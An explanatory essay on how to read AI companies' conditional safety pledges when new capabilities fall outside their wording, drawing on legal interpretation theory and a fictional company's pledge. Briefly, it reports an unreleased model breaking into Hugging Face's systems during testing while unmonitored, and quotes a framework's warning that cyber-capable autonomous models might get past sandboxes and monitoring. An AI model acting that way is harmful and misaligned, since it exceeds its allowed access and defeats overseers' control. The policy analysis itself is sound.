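# How to read conditional AI safety commitments when new capabilities arise

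## What a conditional safety commitment says, and how a new capability can fall outside it

A conditional safety commitment is a public pledge by an AI company of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". X is a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Y is a precaution, such as stronger safeguards, a later release, or a halt to development. These pledges are also called "if-then commitments" and "capability-triggered commitments". Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

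Companies write these pledges before the models in question exist. When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of its policy, it described the policy as an attempt to address risks that did not yet exist but could emerge quickly. It noted that language models in 2023 were essentially chat interfaces. They now browse the web, run code, operate computers and take long series of actions on their own. The if-then form lets a company carry on for now and pay for expensive precautions only when a model turns out to need them.

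Anthropic also hoped that a fixed requirement would force its own staff to build safeguards in time, and that rivals would copy the policy. Both happened to some degree. It also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but this mostly did not happen. Anthropic attributed this partly to politics and partly to the thresholds being far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models clearly came close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it.

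### The main documents

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) originally tied levels of capability to sets of safeguards, which the company calls AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic had defined the lower levels in detail and deliberately left those from ASL-4 upward largely undefined. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

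OpenAI's counterpart is the Preparedness Framework, whose first version (OpenAI, 2023) tracked four areas of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The April 2025 revision, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability levels. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A Critical capability opens a new route to such harm, with no ready precedent. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

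Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without countermeasures could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

In the same month, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, including the three above. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without mitigation, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so the Seoul text is best read as a promise to make conditional commitments.

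All of these began as voluntary documents. California and the European Union have since introduced legal requirements in the same area, and OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit them. OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

### The five parts of a commitment

A complete commitment has a trigger, a scope clause, a duty, someone who decides, and a rule for amendment. OpenAI's 2025 framework has all five.

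The trigger is the condition that brings the duty into force. It is usually a capability threshold, a written description of what a model must be able to do for the duty to apply. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI runs automated tests with preset pass marks, but it treats the scores as indications and decides whether a model has reached the threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

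Scope is the set of systems, capabilities and activities that the commitment covers. OpenAI's scope clause covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, if OpenAI's existing safeguards report does not address the risks of that threshold. Its examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. They also include agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that OpenAI uses only internally, if those agents substantially advance the frontier of capability. Changing how customers can use an old model may bring it back into scope.

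The duty is what the company must do once a model meets the trigger. At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deployment and suitable security during development. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be adequate at that level, so it committed to halting further development until it had.

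At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence, makes recommendations, and settles doubts about whether the framework covers a given model. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on deployment and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, so the company that wrote the commitment also decides whether the commitment's conditions have been met.

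OpenAI describes the framework as a "living document". The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, and the leadership decides on them, as it does on other matters under the framework. The procedure does not require the consent of anyone outside the company. OpenAI also reviews the whole text at least once a year.

### One pledge, four strains

An invented example makes the difficulties easier to see. Suppose that a fictional company, Larkfield, publishes this pledge:

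> If a model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help, we will not release it until we have safeguards against its misuse.

The trigger and the duty are clear enough. Only the words "a model" and "release" indicate the scope. Larkfield does not say who decides or how the commitment can be amended. A new capability can make this sentence hard to apply in four ways.

Larkfield builds a model that can break into well-defended networks, but it stalls once in each attack and a person has to tell it which of two routes to try. Because the model needs human help, it has not met the trigger on a strict reading. It would still be almost as useful to a criminal as a model that had.

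Real thresholds have the same unclear boundaries. In 2023 OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability included a model that could find and develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws) "across all software projects". In 2025 OpenAI changed this phrase to "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model that could attack many such systems, but not every piece of software, would meet the newer description but not the older one.

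A near miss differs from uncertainty about the facts, though the two often occur together. Better experiments could in principle settle whether a model helps novices make weapons, but no experiment will settle whether one hint counts as "human help". Anthropic has described factual uncertainty in biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to establish that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution.

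Sometimes no threshold in a commitment describes a new capability. For example, Larkfield's next model is very bad at hacking but very good at deceiving people, and it can talk bank clerks into transferring money. Larkfield's pledge doesn't mention fraud.

In 2023 OpenAI called its list of risks "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a continuing search for "unknown unknowns". But a capability may also be missing because the company considered it and left it out. OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023 and dropped it in 2025, on the ground that the risk did not fit its criteria for severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for legal requirements, does include a related risk, harmful manipulation, among its risk tiers. The 2025 text also covers some capabilities only partly, as Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without yet giving them full thresholds. One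 is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of harmful actions without human direction. A careful reader will want to know whether a missing capability was deliberately removed or never considered, because the two kinds of omission are different evidence.

**An unforeseen kind of system or use.** This time Larkfield's model does exactly what the trigger describes, but the company never releases it. Instead, the company sets thousands of copies to work on its own software, inside its own network, so the duty not to release the model does not apply. In another case, a model cannot break into anything until a customer connects it to a set of tools and a long-term memory. It is unclear whether the combined system, which can break in, counts as "a model" under the commitment.

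A model can be dangerous before it is released. In 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A pledge like Larkfield's would have imposed no duty before release. OpenAI's own framework, by contrast, covers some internal agents and, where forecasts justify it, models still in development. Even so, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework, and that it would revise the text to reflect future models and the environments in which they operate.

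Capabilities that don't meet the trigger separately can be dangerous in combination. Larkfield has two more models, neither of which meets the trigger. One finds weaknesses in networks but cannot exploit them, and the other exploits any weakness someone points out but cannot find one itself. Connected to each other, they repeatedly break into well-defended networks. A single model can pose the same danger if it has moderate hacking skill and can work unattended for a week.

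In 2023 OpenAI acknowledged that its risk categories were likely to interact, and said it had grouped them partly for efficiency. Its duties took effect when any one category rose in severity. That rule covers a model with one extreme ability, but it is less useful for a model that is moderately capable in two areas and dangerous because of the combination. The 2025 framework addresses one such combination. In its entry for High cyber capability, OpenAI warns that a model with cyber skills "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy might get past the sandboxes and monitoring around it, and so damage the company's ability to track every other risk. That wording was later at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model.

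A commitment has a gap when its wording doesn't settle what it requires in some case. The near miss may not be a gap, because the wording arguably does settle it, though the result is uncomfortable. Readers will disagree about whether the con artist case is a gap. Someone could fairly argue that Larkfield's promise was only about hacking, so the company has no obligation in a case the promise doesn't mention.

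### Interpreting, amending and breaking

Suppose Larkfield releases the model that needs a single hint, with no new safeguards. If its managers conclude that a hint is human help, so the trigger does not apply, they have interpreted the pledge. If they first rewrite the pledge to cover only models that need no human even to choose a target, they have amended it. If they agree that the model meets the trigger and release it anyway, they have broken it. Outsiders see the same release in all three cases, but they should ask for different things. They should ask that an interpretation fit the existing words. An amendment need not fit them, but Larkfield has to be open about the change, and if it broke the pledge, it should admit that.

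Anthropic's record has examples of each. One threshold in version 3.0 of its policy referred to AI compressing two years of AI progress into one. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) explained that readers had taken this to mean either doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said it meant the rate of improvement, and rewrote the definition in version 3.1. Although this changed the text, in substance it was an interpretation.

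The threshold still needed interpretation after its definition was made clearer. In November 2026 Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for doubling the pace of progress, based on what it expected from future models. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares this statement with the system card (the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a company publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier. Anthropic judged in the system card, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

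Version 2.2, which Anthropic published in May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats that Anthropic had to guard against. A revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called the change minor, and made it in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect.

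The line between breaching a policy, interpreting it and revising it is least clear in a review that Anthropic published in October 2024, where it admitted to a few failures to meet "the full letter" of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. The old policy had defined that interval ambiguously, and the new version clarified how to count it and lengthened it to six months. Anthropic had also replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without changing the policy first. It conceded that one could read the old text as requiring such a change, so whether this was a breach depends on the interpretation. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk, and they probably did, but an outsider would have had trouble classifying them without Anthropic's account.

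When a commitment's text doesn't clearly settle whether it covers a new capability, there are four main views of how to proceed. Some people think the commitment's scope depends on what the published text would mean to a reasonable reader. Others think it depends on what the commitment was supposed to achieve, and a third group would defer to the company's own account of what it meant. A fourth group thinks that interpretation cannot answer a question the drafters never considered, and that the company has to make a new agreement.

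## The view that the published words decide

The main argument for reading a commitment by its published words is that outsiders can see only those words. A customer, a regulator or a rival company can read Larkfield's pledge, but they were not in the meetings where Larkfield's managers argued over it. An outsider who bought from Larkfield because of the pledge, or published a matching one, had only the text to rely on and can check only the text later.

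The company's own account of what it meant can't replace the published words in deciding what a pledge requires. If Larkfield's reading of its pledge were always correct, it could adopt a reading that permitted any release it wanted. The only breaches would be those it admitted to, so the pledge would rule out almost nothing. The company also has a lot of money at stake by the time a dispute arises, whereas it wrote the text before it knew which reading would suit it.

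Outsiders can check what the published words require, but they usually can't check whether a model meets those requirements, because the company runs most of the tests and interprets the results. This limits the argument, but fixed wording at least ensures that both sides are arguing about the same question.

### Hart's park

Much of the legal debate over how far words can settle a case goes back to an example in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, by the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958). Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes.

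Hart argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, made up of standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not use it to lay down rules. A "penumbra" of debatable cases surrounds this core, and these cases share some features with the standard case but lack others. Human invention keeps producing more of them. An electric scooter, for example, has wheels and a motor and carries a person, but it is smaller than most bicycles.

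Hart thought logic can't classify cases in the penumbra. Someone has to take responsibility for deciding them, and should do so in light of the rule's social aims. He was scathing about judges who pretend otherwise. Such a judge might define a vehicle by the features of a car, which runs on land, can carry a person and propels itself, and so ban an electric toy car but allow bicycles.

So Hart claimed only that words decide the core cases without help from purposes. As he put it, "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines". The American legal scholar Lon Fuller disputed even that. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer 2008) describes Fuller's reply as a challenge to the idea that language determines a core.

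Hart also noted that when it is debatable how a criminal statute applies, a judge may think it fairer to choose the meaning that would first occur to an ordinary person. He counted this as a social policy in its own right, though possibly a bad one. Similarly, if a company wants strangers to rely on its public pledge, that is a good reason to read the pledge as strangers would.

### How to read a clause

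Courts use rules of thumb called canons to interpret disputed texts. Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, a chapter of teaching materials on contract law, lists twenty of them. It also reprints parts of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute. A public safety pledge is not usually a contract, since nobody outside the company has given anything in return for it, so these rules don't bind AI companies. They are still useful because they show how professionals interpret disputed promises.

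The reader starts with the ordinary meaning of the words. If a fire insurance policy covers lumber in "sheds", it does not cover lumber in the basement of a two-storey warehouse. Technical terms take their technical meaning when used within their field, and this can change even what a number means. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a contract for horsemeat scraps requires at least 50% protein, but both parties know that the trade treats 49.5% as 50%, so scraps with 49.5% protein satisfy the contract. In the same way, if a capability threshold refers to "hardened" computer systems, the word would mean whatever security researchers mean by it, if they have agreed on a meaning.

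Even a common word can have an ordinary meaning too unclear to settle a dispute. In 1960 the American judge Henry Friendly had to decide what "chicken" meant. A Swiss company had ordered frozen chicken from a New York seller, expecting young birds for broiling and frying, but many of the birds that arrived were stewing chickens. Dictionaries supported both sides. Friendly looked at the rest of the contract, which called for government-inspected chicken, and at the government's regulations, which listed stewing chicken as a class of chicken. The buyer had offered 33 cents a pound for the larger birds, less than young ones of that size cost at the time. One witness testified that "chicken" meant a broiler, but in his own dealings he wrote "broiler" when he wanted one. The buyer lost because it had to show that the contract used the word in the narrower sense, and it did not. Friendly added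 that the seller's private belief would not have mattered if it had not matched some objective meaning of the word.

The reader should also look for an interpretation that gives every phrase a purpose. If one reading makes a clause pointless, another is probably better, since people rarely put words into a careful agreement for no reason. This canon matters to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute over the words "in conjunction with". But it is far from infallible. The Restatement acknowledges that even agreements tailored to one transaction sometimes contain redundant or meaningless provisions.

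A list usually implies that anything missing from it is excluded. A lease that allows a tenant to keep cats and rabbits probably does not allow a dog. Lawyers call this inference *expressio unius*. It depends on the list looking complete. A lease that allowed "pets such as cats and rabbits" would not support it, and OpenAI's 2023 list of risks supports it only weakly, because OpenAI described the list as incomplete.

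If a specific clause conflicts with a general one, the specific clause takes precedence. The Restatement explains that people commonly use general language without a clear idea of its full scope, and think harder when they write something exact. The rule doesn't apply when both clauses can be followed. In another illustration, the printed part of a shipping contract entitles a ship to its turn in loading, and someone has written underneath that the ship is to load promptly. The ship can do both by waiting its turn and then loading without delay. Likewise, if a company promises in its introduction not to release dangerous models, and later promises particular safeguards against hacking, the two promises don't conflict and the broader one still applies.

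### Whose understanding counts

All of this assumes that a reader's understanding of a promise matters more than the writer's. William Paley, an English clergyman, gave a reason in *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785). He told the story of Temures, a conqueror who promised the garrison of Sebastia that he would shed no blood if they surrendered. They surrendered, and he buried them alive. Temures had kept his promise in the sense he privately intended. Paley thought a promiser's private meaning could not be binding, because people could then raise expectations they never meant to satisfy. He also didn't think a promiser was bound by whatever the other side happened to understand, because people could then be committed to things they had never undertaken. He concluded that a promiser is bound to what he believed the other side took him to be promising.

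For a public pledge, Paley's rule usually gives the words their ordinary meaning, since a company would expect strangers to read them that way. But suppose Larkfield knew, when it published its pledge, that its readers all took "release" to include lending a model to business partners for trials. Under Paley's rule, Larkfield would be bound by that meaning, even if a dictionary defined the word more narrowly.

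Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), held that a promiser must do what both sides understood the promise to include, whether explicit or tacit. He saw a difficulty with promises that people make to a whole community in a set form of words. The community may not share one understanding, and usage may loosen until the people making the promise no longer mean what an ordinary reader would take the words to mean. Sidgwick had faced this problem himself, and resigned a Cambridge fellowship in 1869 because he could no longer honestly subscribe to the doctrines of the Church of England. AI policies also have mixed audiences, and a security researcher and an investor may read the same threshold differently.

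Under section 201 of the Restatement, if both parties attached the same meaning to a term, that meaning governs. If they attached different meanings, the result depends on what each had reason to know. If one party had reason to know how the other understood the term, and the other had no reason to suspect any difference, the unsuspecting party's meaning prevails. If both had reason to know, or neither did, neither meaning binds, and the parties may have no agreement.

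This rule would favour the public in most disputes over public pledges. A company can find out how people read its policy, because they write about it, but outsiders can't discover a meaning that the company has kept to itself. Section 211, on standard forms, also fits public pledges well. Many people sign such forms and few read them, so where reasonable a court gives the form one meaning for everybody in the same position, whatever each of them thought it meant.

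A company might answer that it has always applied its threshold narrowly, and that its practice shows what the threshold means. Under section 202, past practice carries great weight if the other side knew about it, could have objected and went along with it. The drafters give no weight to self-serving conduct by one party alone.

When two reasonable meanings remain, a court applying Section 206, whose text appears on the legal database Trans-Lex, generally prefers the one that operates against the party who supplied the words. *Joyner v. Adams*, a 1987 North Carolina case that Open Casebook reprints, shows when this is fair. A developer who leased some land owed extra rent unless he developed all of it by a deadline. On the last lot he had laid water and sewer lines but put up no building, and he and the landowner disagreed about whether that counted as developing it. The trial judge read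 the clause against the developer, as its drafter, and awarded the landowner almost $94,000. The appeal court held that the judge should not have used the rule, because both sides knew the property business, had bargained as equals and had gone over the clause closely, and nobody had shown which of them chose the words.

The court also explained that the rule exists because whoever chooses the words is likely to have looked after their own interests, is more likely to have known where the text was uncertain, and may even have left it obscure on purpose. An AI company writing its own policy fits this description much better than the developer did, because it chooses the words alone and the public has no chance to bargain over them.

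The case for reading ambiguous words against the company is therefore strong, but only as a tie-breaker. The Joyner court was clear that the rule does not show what anyone meant. Companies might also promise less if the readings are harsh enough, since a company that never publishes a policy has no ambiguous words to read against it.

Anthropic's threshold about compressing two years of AI progress into one shows what is at stake. Readers found two meanings in it, doubling researchers' productivity and doubling the rate of progress. The first is probably easier to reach, because progress also depends on things like computing power. Someone interpreting the ambiguity against the drafter would then have chosen productivity, which is not what Anthropic said it meant.

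### Old licences and new technology

Judges in copyright cases often have to decide whether the words of a license cover a technology that barely existed when the parties wrote them. An author licenses a work for one kind of use, somebody invents another, and the two sides disagree about who holds the rights to the new use.

In 1930 Hans Bartsch assigned Warner Brothers the film rights to a German musical play, known in America as *Maytime*. The contract granted "the motion picture rights throughout the world", including the right to "copyright, vend, license and exhibit" the resulting films. MGM took over the rights in 1935, made a very successful film and began licensing it for television in 1958. Bartsch's widow sued. Friendly (1968), the judge who had decided the chicken case, ruled for MGM in *Bartsch v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer, Inc*.

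Friendly relied on the word "exhibit", because to exhibit a film is to show it by any method, including television. The contract also covered reproducing the play by cinematography "or any process analogous thereto", and the lower court had thought that television was such a process. Friendly doubted it, because broadcasting pictures into millions of homes seemed to him too unlike projecting them onto a screen. Bartsch was dead and Warner's lawyer could not remember the negotiations, so Friendly saw no hope of reconstructing what anyone had intended. If the words were broad enough to cover the new use, he thought it fairer to expect the person granting the rights to negotiate an exception. He also worried that a deadlock between the two sides might keep the film off television altogether.

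The decision does not cover the hardest kind of case, a medium that was completely unknown when the parties signed. Knowledgeable people in the film business already saw television's possibilities in 1930, and Friendly relied on this to distinguish an earlier New York case about such a medium. New York law did not expect anyone to reserve rights in an invention they could not have known about.

Thirty years later the same court considered video. In 1939 Igor Stravinsky licensed *The Rite of Spring* to Disney for $6,000. Disney could record the music "in any manner, medium or form" for use in one motion picture, which became *Fantasia*. In 1991 Disney released the film on video, and sales brought in more than $360 million. Stravinsky's music publisher argued that the licence did not extend to video. Leval (1998) held in *Boosey & Hawkes Music Publishers, Ltd. v. The Walt Disney Company* that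 the basic grant covered video.

Leval's opinion comes close to a general defence of reading by words. Judges normally ask what the parties intended, but this is unlikely to help with a use the parties weren't thinking about. Industry custom is unlikely to help either, because the use is new. After enough years, the witnesses and papers may also be gone. The words remain, and both sides ought to be able to rely on them, so anyone who wants to depart from the most reasonable reading should have negotiated for language that says so. Leval insisted that this rule favours neither authors nor studios. He conceded that it was "not an altogether happy solution" to leave an author with no share of profits from a channel nobody foresaw.

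Leval cited a 1988 decision that went the other way, in which a federal appeal court in the western United States reasoned from the purpose of copyright law and refused to extend a television licence to videocassettes. Disney also did not win outright. A separate clause made the licence conditional on performance in theatres with licences from ASCAP, a society that collects fees for composers. Leval found the wording of that clause unclear and sent the issue back for trial, where both sides could bring evidence from outside the contract.

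Narrower words produced the opposite result for e-books. Between 1961 and 1982, the novelists William Styron, Kurt Vonnegut and Robert B. Parker granted their publishers the right to "print, publish and sell the work in book form". In February 2001 a new company, Rosetta Books, began selling eight of their novels as e-books under its own contracts with the authors. Random House, which held the old rights, sued the next day. That July, in *Random House, Inc. v. Rosetta Books LLC*, Stein refused to halt the sales while the case went on.

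Stein took the ordinary meaning of "book" from Random House's own dictionary, which defined it as a written or printed work, usually on bound sheets of paper. The contracts also granted separate rights to book club editions, reprints and Braille, which would have been unnecessary if "in book form" already covered every kind of book. The authors had crossed out some of the rights on the publisher's printed form, and the publishing trade understood the phrase as a limited grant. Some of the contracts mentioned future technology in a clause on "Xerox and other forms of copying, either now in use or hereafter developed", but Stein concluded from the context that the clause concerned photocopying.

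He distinguished the two film cases partly because their wording was far broader. He also argued that a film on television or tape is still a film, whereas text that a reader can search, resize and annotate through software is a separate medium from print. This second argument seems less convincing because television is also very different from cinema, as Friendly had pointed out.

The appeal court upheld Stein's refusal in 2002 but left the meaning of "book" undecided. According to *Additional Developments-Copyright*, a digest of cases in a Berkeley law journal, the court gave weight to the danger that an injunction would put Rosetta out of business. Publishers Weekly (2002) reported in March that the judges also saw "some appeal" in the argument that an e-book is simply a form of book. The two companies had settled by November, according to Publishers Weekly (2002). The case therefore demonstrates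 the method well but is a weak precedent on e-books.

The breadth of a text seems to have mattered more in these disputes than its age. "In any manner, medium or form" covered video after 52 years, while "in book form" did not, at least before Stein, cover e-books after 19. The burden that Friendly and Leval described also fits AI pledges fairly well. It falls on the party giving something up, who must write in any exceptions. That party is the author in a licence and the company in a safety pledge. If a company promises safeguards for "any model" with some ability, it can't easily argue later that it meant only chatbots.

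### Words written in ignorance

One objection is that words can't settle a question their writers never considered. The officials who banned vehicles from the park had never heard of delivery robots, so they decided nothing about them, and a reader who finds a decision in the word "vehicle" has made it up.

People use general words so that they don't have to foresee every case. Someone who promises to return every book she borrows has promised to return books that no one has written yet. A ban on vehicles applies to a car that goes on sale next year, even though the person who made the rule never pictured that car, because the word "vehicles" describes it.

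This reply works well when the new thing clearly fits the description, but it is weaker in Hart's penumbra, where the new thing lacks some of the features that made the word apt. The point about people using general language without a clear idea of its scope also helps the objector. The Restatement also accepts that a search for the parties' meaning can be fruitless, in which case a court has to use separate rules for filling gaps instead of interpretation.

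AI companies have a weaker claim to ignorance than Bartsch, who had only one invention to think about. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their policies because they expected models with abilities they could not yet describe. A drafter who chooses a general word in that situation can expect it to be applied to strange cases. International courts have sometimes reasoned similarly about generic terms in long-lasting treaties, allowing their meaning to evolve.

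### Larkfield's pledge, read by its words

Larkfield's pledge applies to a model that can break into a well-defended network "without human help". On the most natural reading, it doesn't cover the model that needs one hint per attack, because a hint is human help. The phrase can't mean without any human involvement, since somebody has to start the program, and a trigger that no model could meet would leave the pledge with no effect. But giving advice during an attack is more help than starting the program. To show that the pledge covers this model, Larkfield's critics would need evidence of a custom like the one in the horsemeat trade, perhaps that security researchers ordinarily call an attack autonomous if the attacker needed only one tip. Without such evidence, anyone who thinks the published words decide has to accept that Larkfield may release a model almost as dangerous as the one it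 promised to hold back.

The model that talks bank clerks into transferring money has not broken into a network, so the pledge does not apply. The case is harder if the model persuades an employee to reveal a password and then logs in. Most people would call that breaking in, though Larkfield could reply that the employee helped. But a burglar who tricks a doorman is still working alone, so the better reading is that "human help" means help from whoever is running the model.

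Another model can break in only after a customer connects it to tools and a memory. Here the ordinary sense of "can" supports the critics, because we say a locksmith can open a lock even though locksmiths need tools to do it. If customers routinely connect models to such equipment, the model meets the trigger before Larkfield releases it.

The pair of models that break in together is harder to decide, because the pledge refers to "a model" and neither can do it alone. The Restatement lets a reader treat a singular as a plural where the context calls for it. Anyone worried about break-ins probably wouldn't care how many models took part, but that argument relies on the pledge's purpose as well as its words. A reader who wanted to rely only on the words could call them ambiguous and read them against Larkfield, which wrote them.

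The thousands of copies working inside Larkfield's own network are the most uncomfortable case. Releasing a model means letting other people have it, and Larkfield has not done that. The word is clear here, so the rule that doubtful wording is read against the drafter does not apply. Larkfield could have written "release or use", much as OpenAI's framework explicitly covers some internal agents. Because it didn't, it has no duty under the pledge, however dangerous the copies may be, and anyone who thinks it should have one would have to persuade Larkfield to amend the text.

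## The view that the purpose decides

People who read by purpose think that a commitment's scope depends on what the commitment was for. A new case falls within it if leaving the case out would defeat that aim. Larkfield, for example, was worried about hacking, so it promised not to release a dangerous hacking model. If thousands of copies of such a model are at work inside its own network, the danger it was worried about is already present. Concluding that the pledge doesn't apply, because nobody has "released" anything, would defeat the pledge's only purpose.

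The argument is stronger for AI policies than for most promises. A company words its policy with its current systems in mind, and in 2023 those were mostly chatbots. The fear behind the policy, that a model might help someone kill thousands of people, goes out of date much more slowly. If the wording no longer fits the fear after a few years, the wording is more likely to be what is outdated.

Reading a pledge by its purpose also helps prevent evasion. Suppose Larkfield alters its model so that it stops halfway through every attack and waits for somebody to press a button. The model can no longer break in "without human help", so on a strict reading Larkfield may release it. A defender of strict reading could answer that pressing a button isn't really help. That seems right, but mainly because the button doesn't make the model less dangerous, and anyone who gives that reason is relying on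 the pledge's purpose.

A hospital reassured by Larkfield's pledge is counting on not being hacked. Although outsiders see only the published words, the hospital would be surprised to learn that its protection depended on which verb the pledge used.

### Fuller's truck

Lon Fuller made the best-known argument for reading by purpose in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), a reply to Hart. Hart had thought that a ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, whatever the ban is for. Fuller argued that the ban seems easy to apply to cars only because we can see roughly what it is for. It might protect the park's quiet or the safety of people walking there. A noisy car threatens both, so nobody has to work out which purpose the ban serves.

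Fuller then imagined some local patriots who want to mount a truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other residents think it is an eyesore and invoke the ban. The truck works perfectly, so it meets any dictionary definition of a vehicle, but on its pedestal it won't make noise or run anyone over. Fuller asked whether it belonged to Hart's core or his penumbra.

His second example is a law that fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who was sitting upright and gently snoring at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Under the law's wording, only the passenger is guilty. Fuller asked whether a judge who freed the passenger and fined the other man would have been unfaithful to the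 law, and he clearly thought not. Judging by the law's purpose therefore reverses the result for both men.

He also offered an unfinished sentence: "All improvements must be promptly reported to". If the missing words are "the head nurse", the improvements are in patients' health, and if they are "the Town Planning Authority", the improvements are probably buildings. Fuller thought we work this out by asking what the rule could be for, or as he put it, "What evil does it seek to avert?" OpenAI's High threshold in biology has a similar word. To reach the threshold, a model must give novices "meaningful" assistance, and it is hard to say how much help is meaningful without knowing what harm OpenAI wants to prevent.

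Schauer reads Fuller as insisting that a rule's language can never determine a legal outcome by itself. Fuller's examples don't support a claim that strong. Someone on Hart's side can say that the truck is plainly a vehicle, that the ban plainly covers it, and that the town should make an exception. In that case, Fuller has shown that clear words sometimes give silly results, not that the words are unclear. The difference matters for safety pledges because someone has to grant the exceptions, usually the company.

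### The mischief rule

English judges had a narrower version of this idea long before Fuller. In *Heydon's Case* (1584), reported by Edward Coke, the court listed four things to consider when interpreting a statute: what the law was before, what "mischief and defect" that law had failed to deal with, what remedy Parliament chose, and the true reason for that remedy. Judges should then choose the reading that suppresses the mischief and advances the remedy, and they should stop "subtle inventions and evasions".

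The dispute was about land that two men named Ware held for life by copyhold, a customary tenure recorded in a manor's rolls. According to the text of the case on the legal database judy.legal, the judges decided that a copyhold of this kind was an "estate for life" within both the words and the meaning of the statute, which made Heydon's later lease of the same land void. So even in the founding case, the statute's words and purpose supported the same result.

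Bray (2021), in *The Mischief Rule*, defends the rule and finds two lasting uses for it: blocking clever evasions, such as Larkfield's button, and limiting the scope of broad words. His example of the second, in a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, is a Tennessee statute that came before a court in 1902. When an animal was on the tracks, the statute required a train's engineer to sound the whistle, apply the brakes and use every possible means to stop. Squirrels are animals, as cows and horses are, and no dictionary defines "animal" in a way that excludes only squirrels. A reader who knows what problem led to the statute, presumably collisions with livestock, has a reason to interpret the word more narrowly and exclude squirrels.

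In another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Bray distinguishes the mischief, which is the problem that led lawmakers to act, from the purpose, which is what they hoped to bring about. The distinction is useful for AI policies because there is often better evidence of what a company was worried about than of everything it hoped its policy would achieve.

American lawyers divide over these questions into purposivists and textualists. Brannon's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023), written for the US Congress, explains that purposivists prefer the interpretation that advances a statute's purpose, while textualists mostly confine themselves to its text. The two approaches overlap. *Are We All Textualists Now?* (2026) quotes Antonin Scalia, the best-known textualist judge, who accepted that a text's evident purpose is an essential part of the context that gives its words meaning. Scalia also noticed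 that purposivist judges usually say they will begin with the text. Some commentators now regard the difference as a matter of degree, but it is still large when the words are clear and the purpose supports a different reading, as with the copies inside Larkfield's network.

### Tourists and downloads

International law combines words and purpose in a single rule. Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires readers to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and "in the light of its object and purpose". Readers don't have to find an ambiguity before considering the purpose, but the purpose only helps them interpret the treaty's terms and does not replace those terms.

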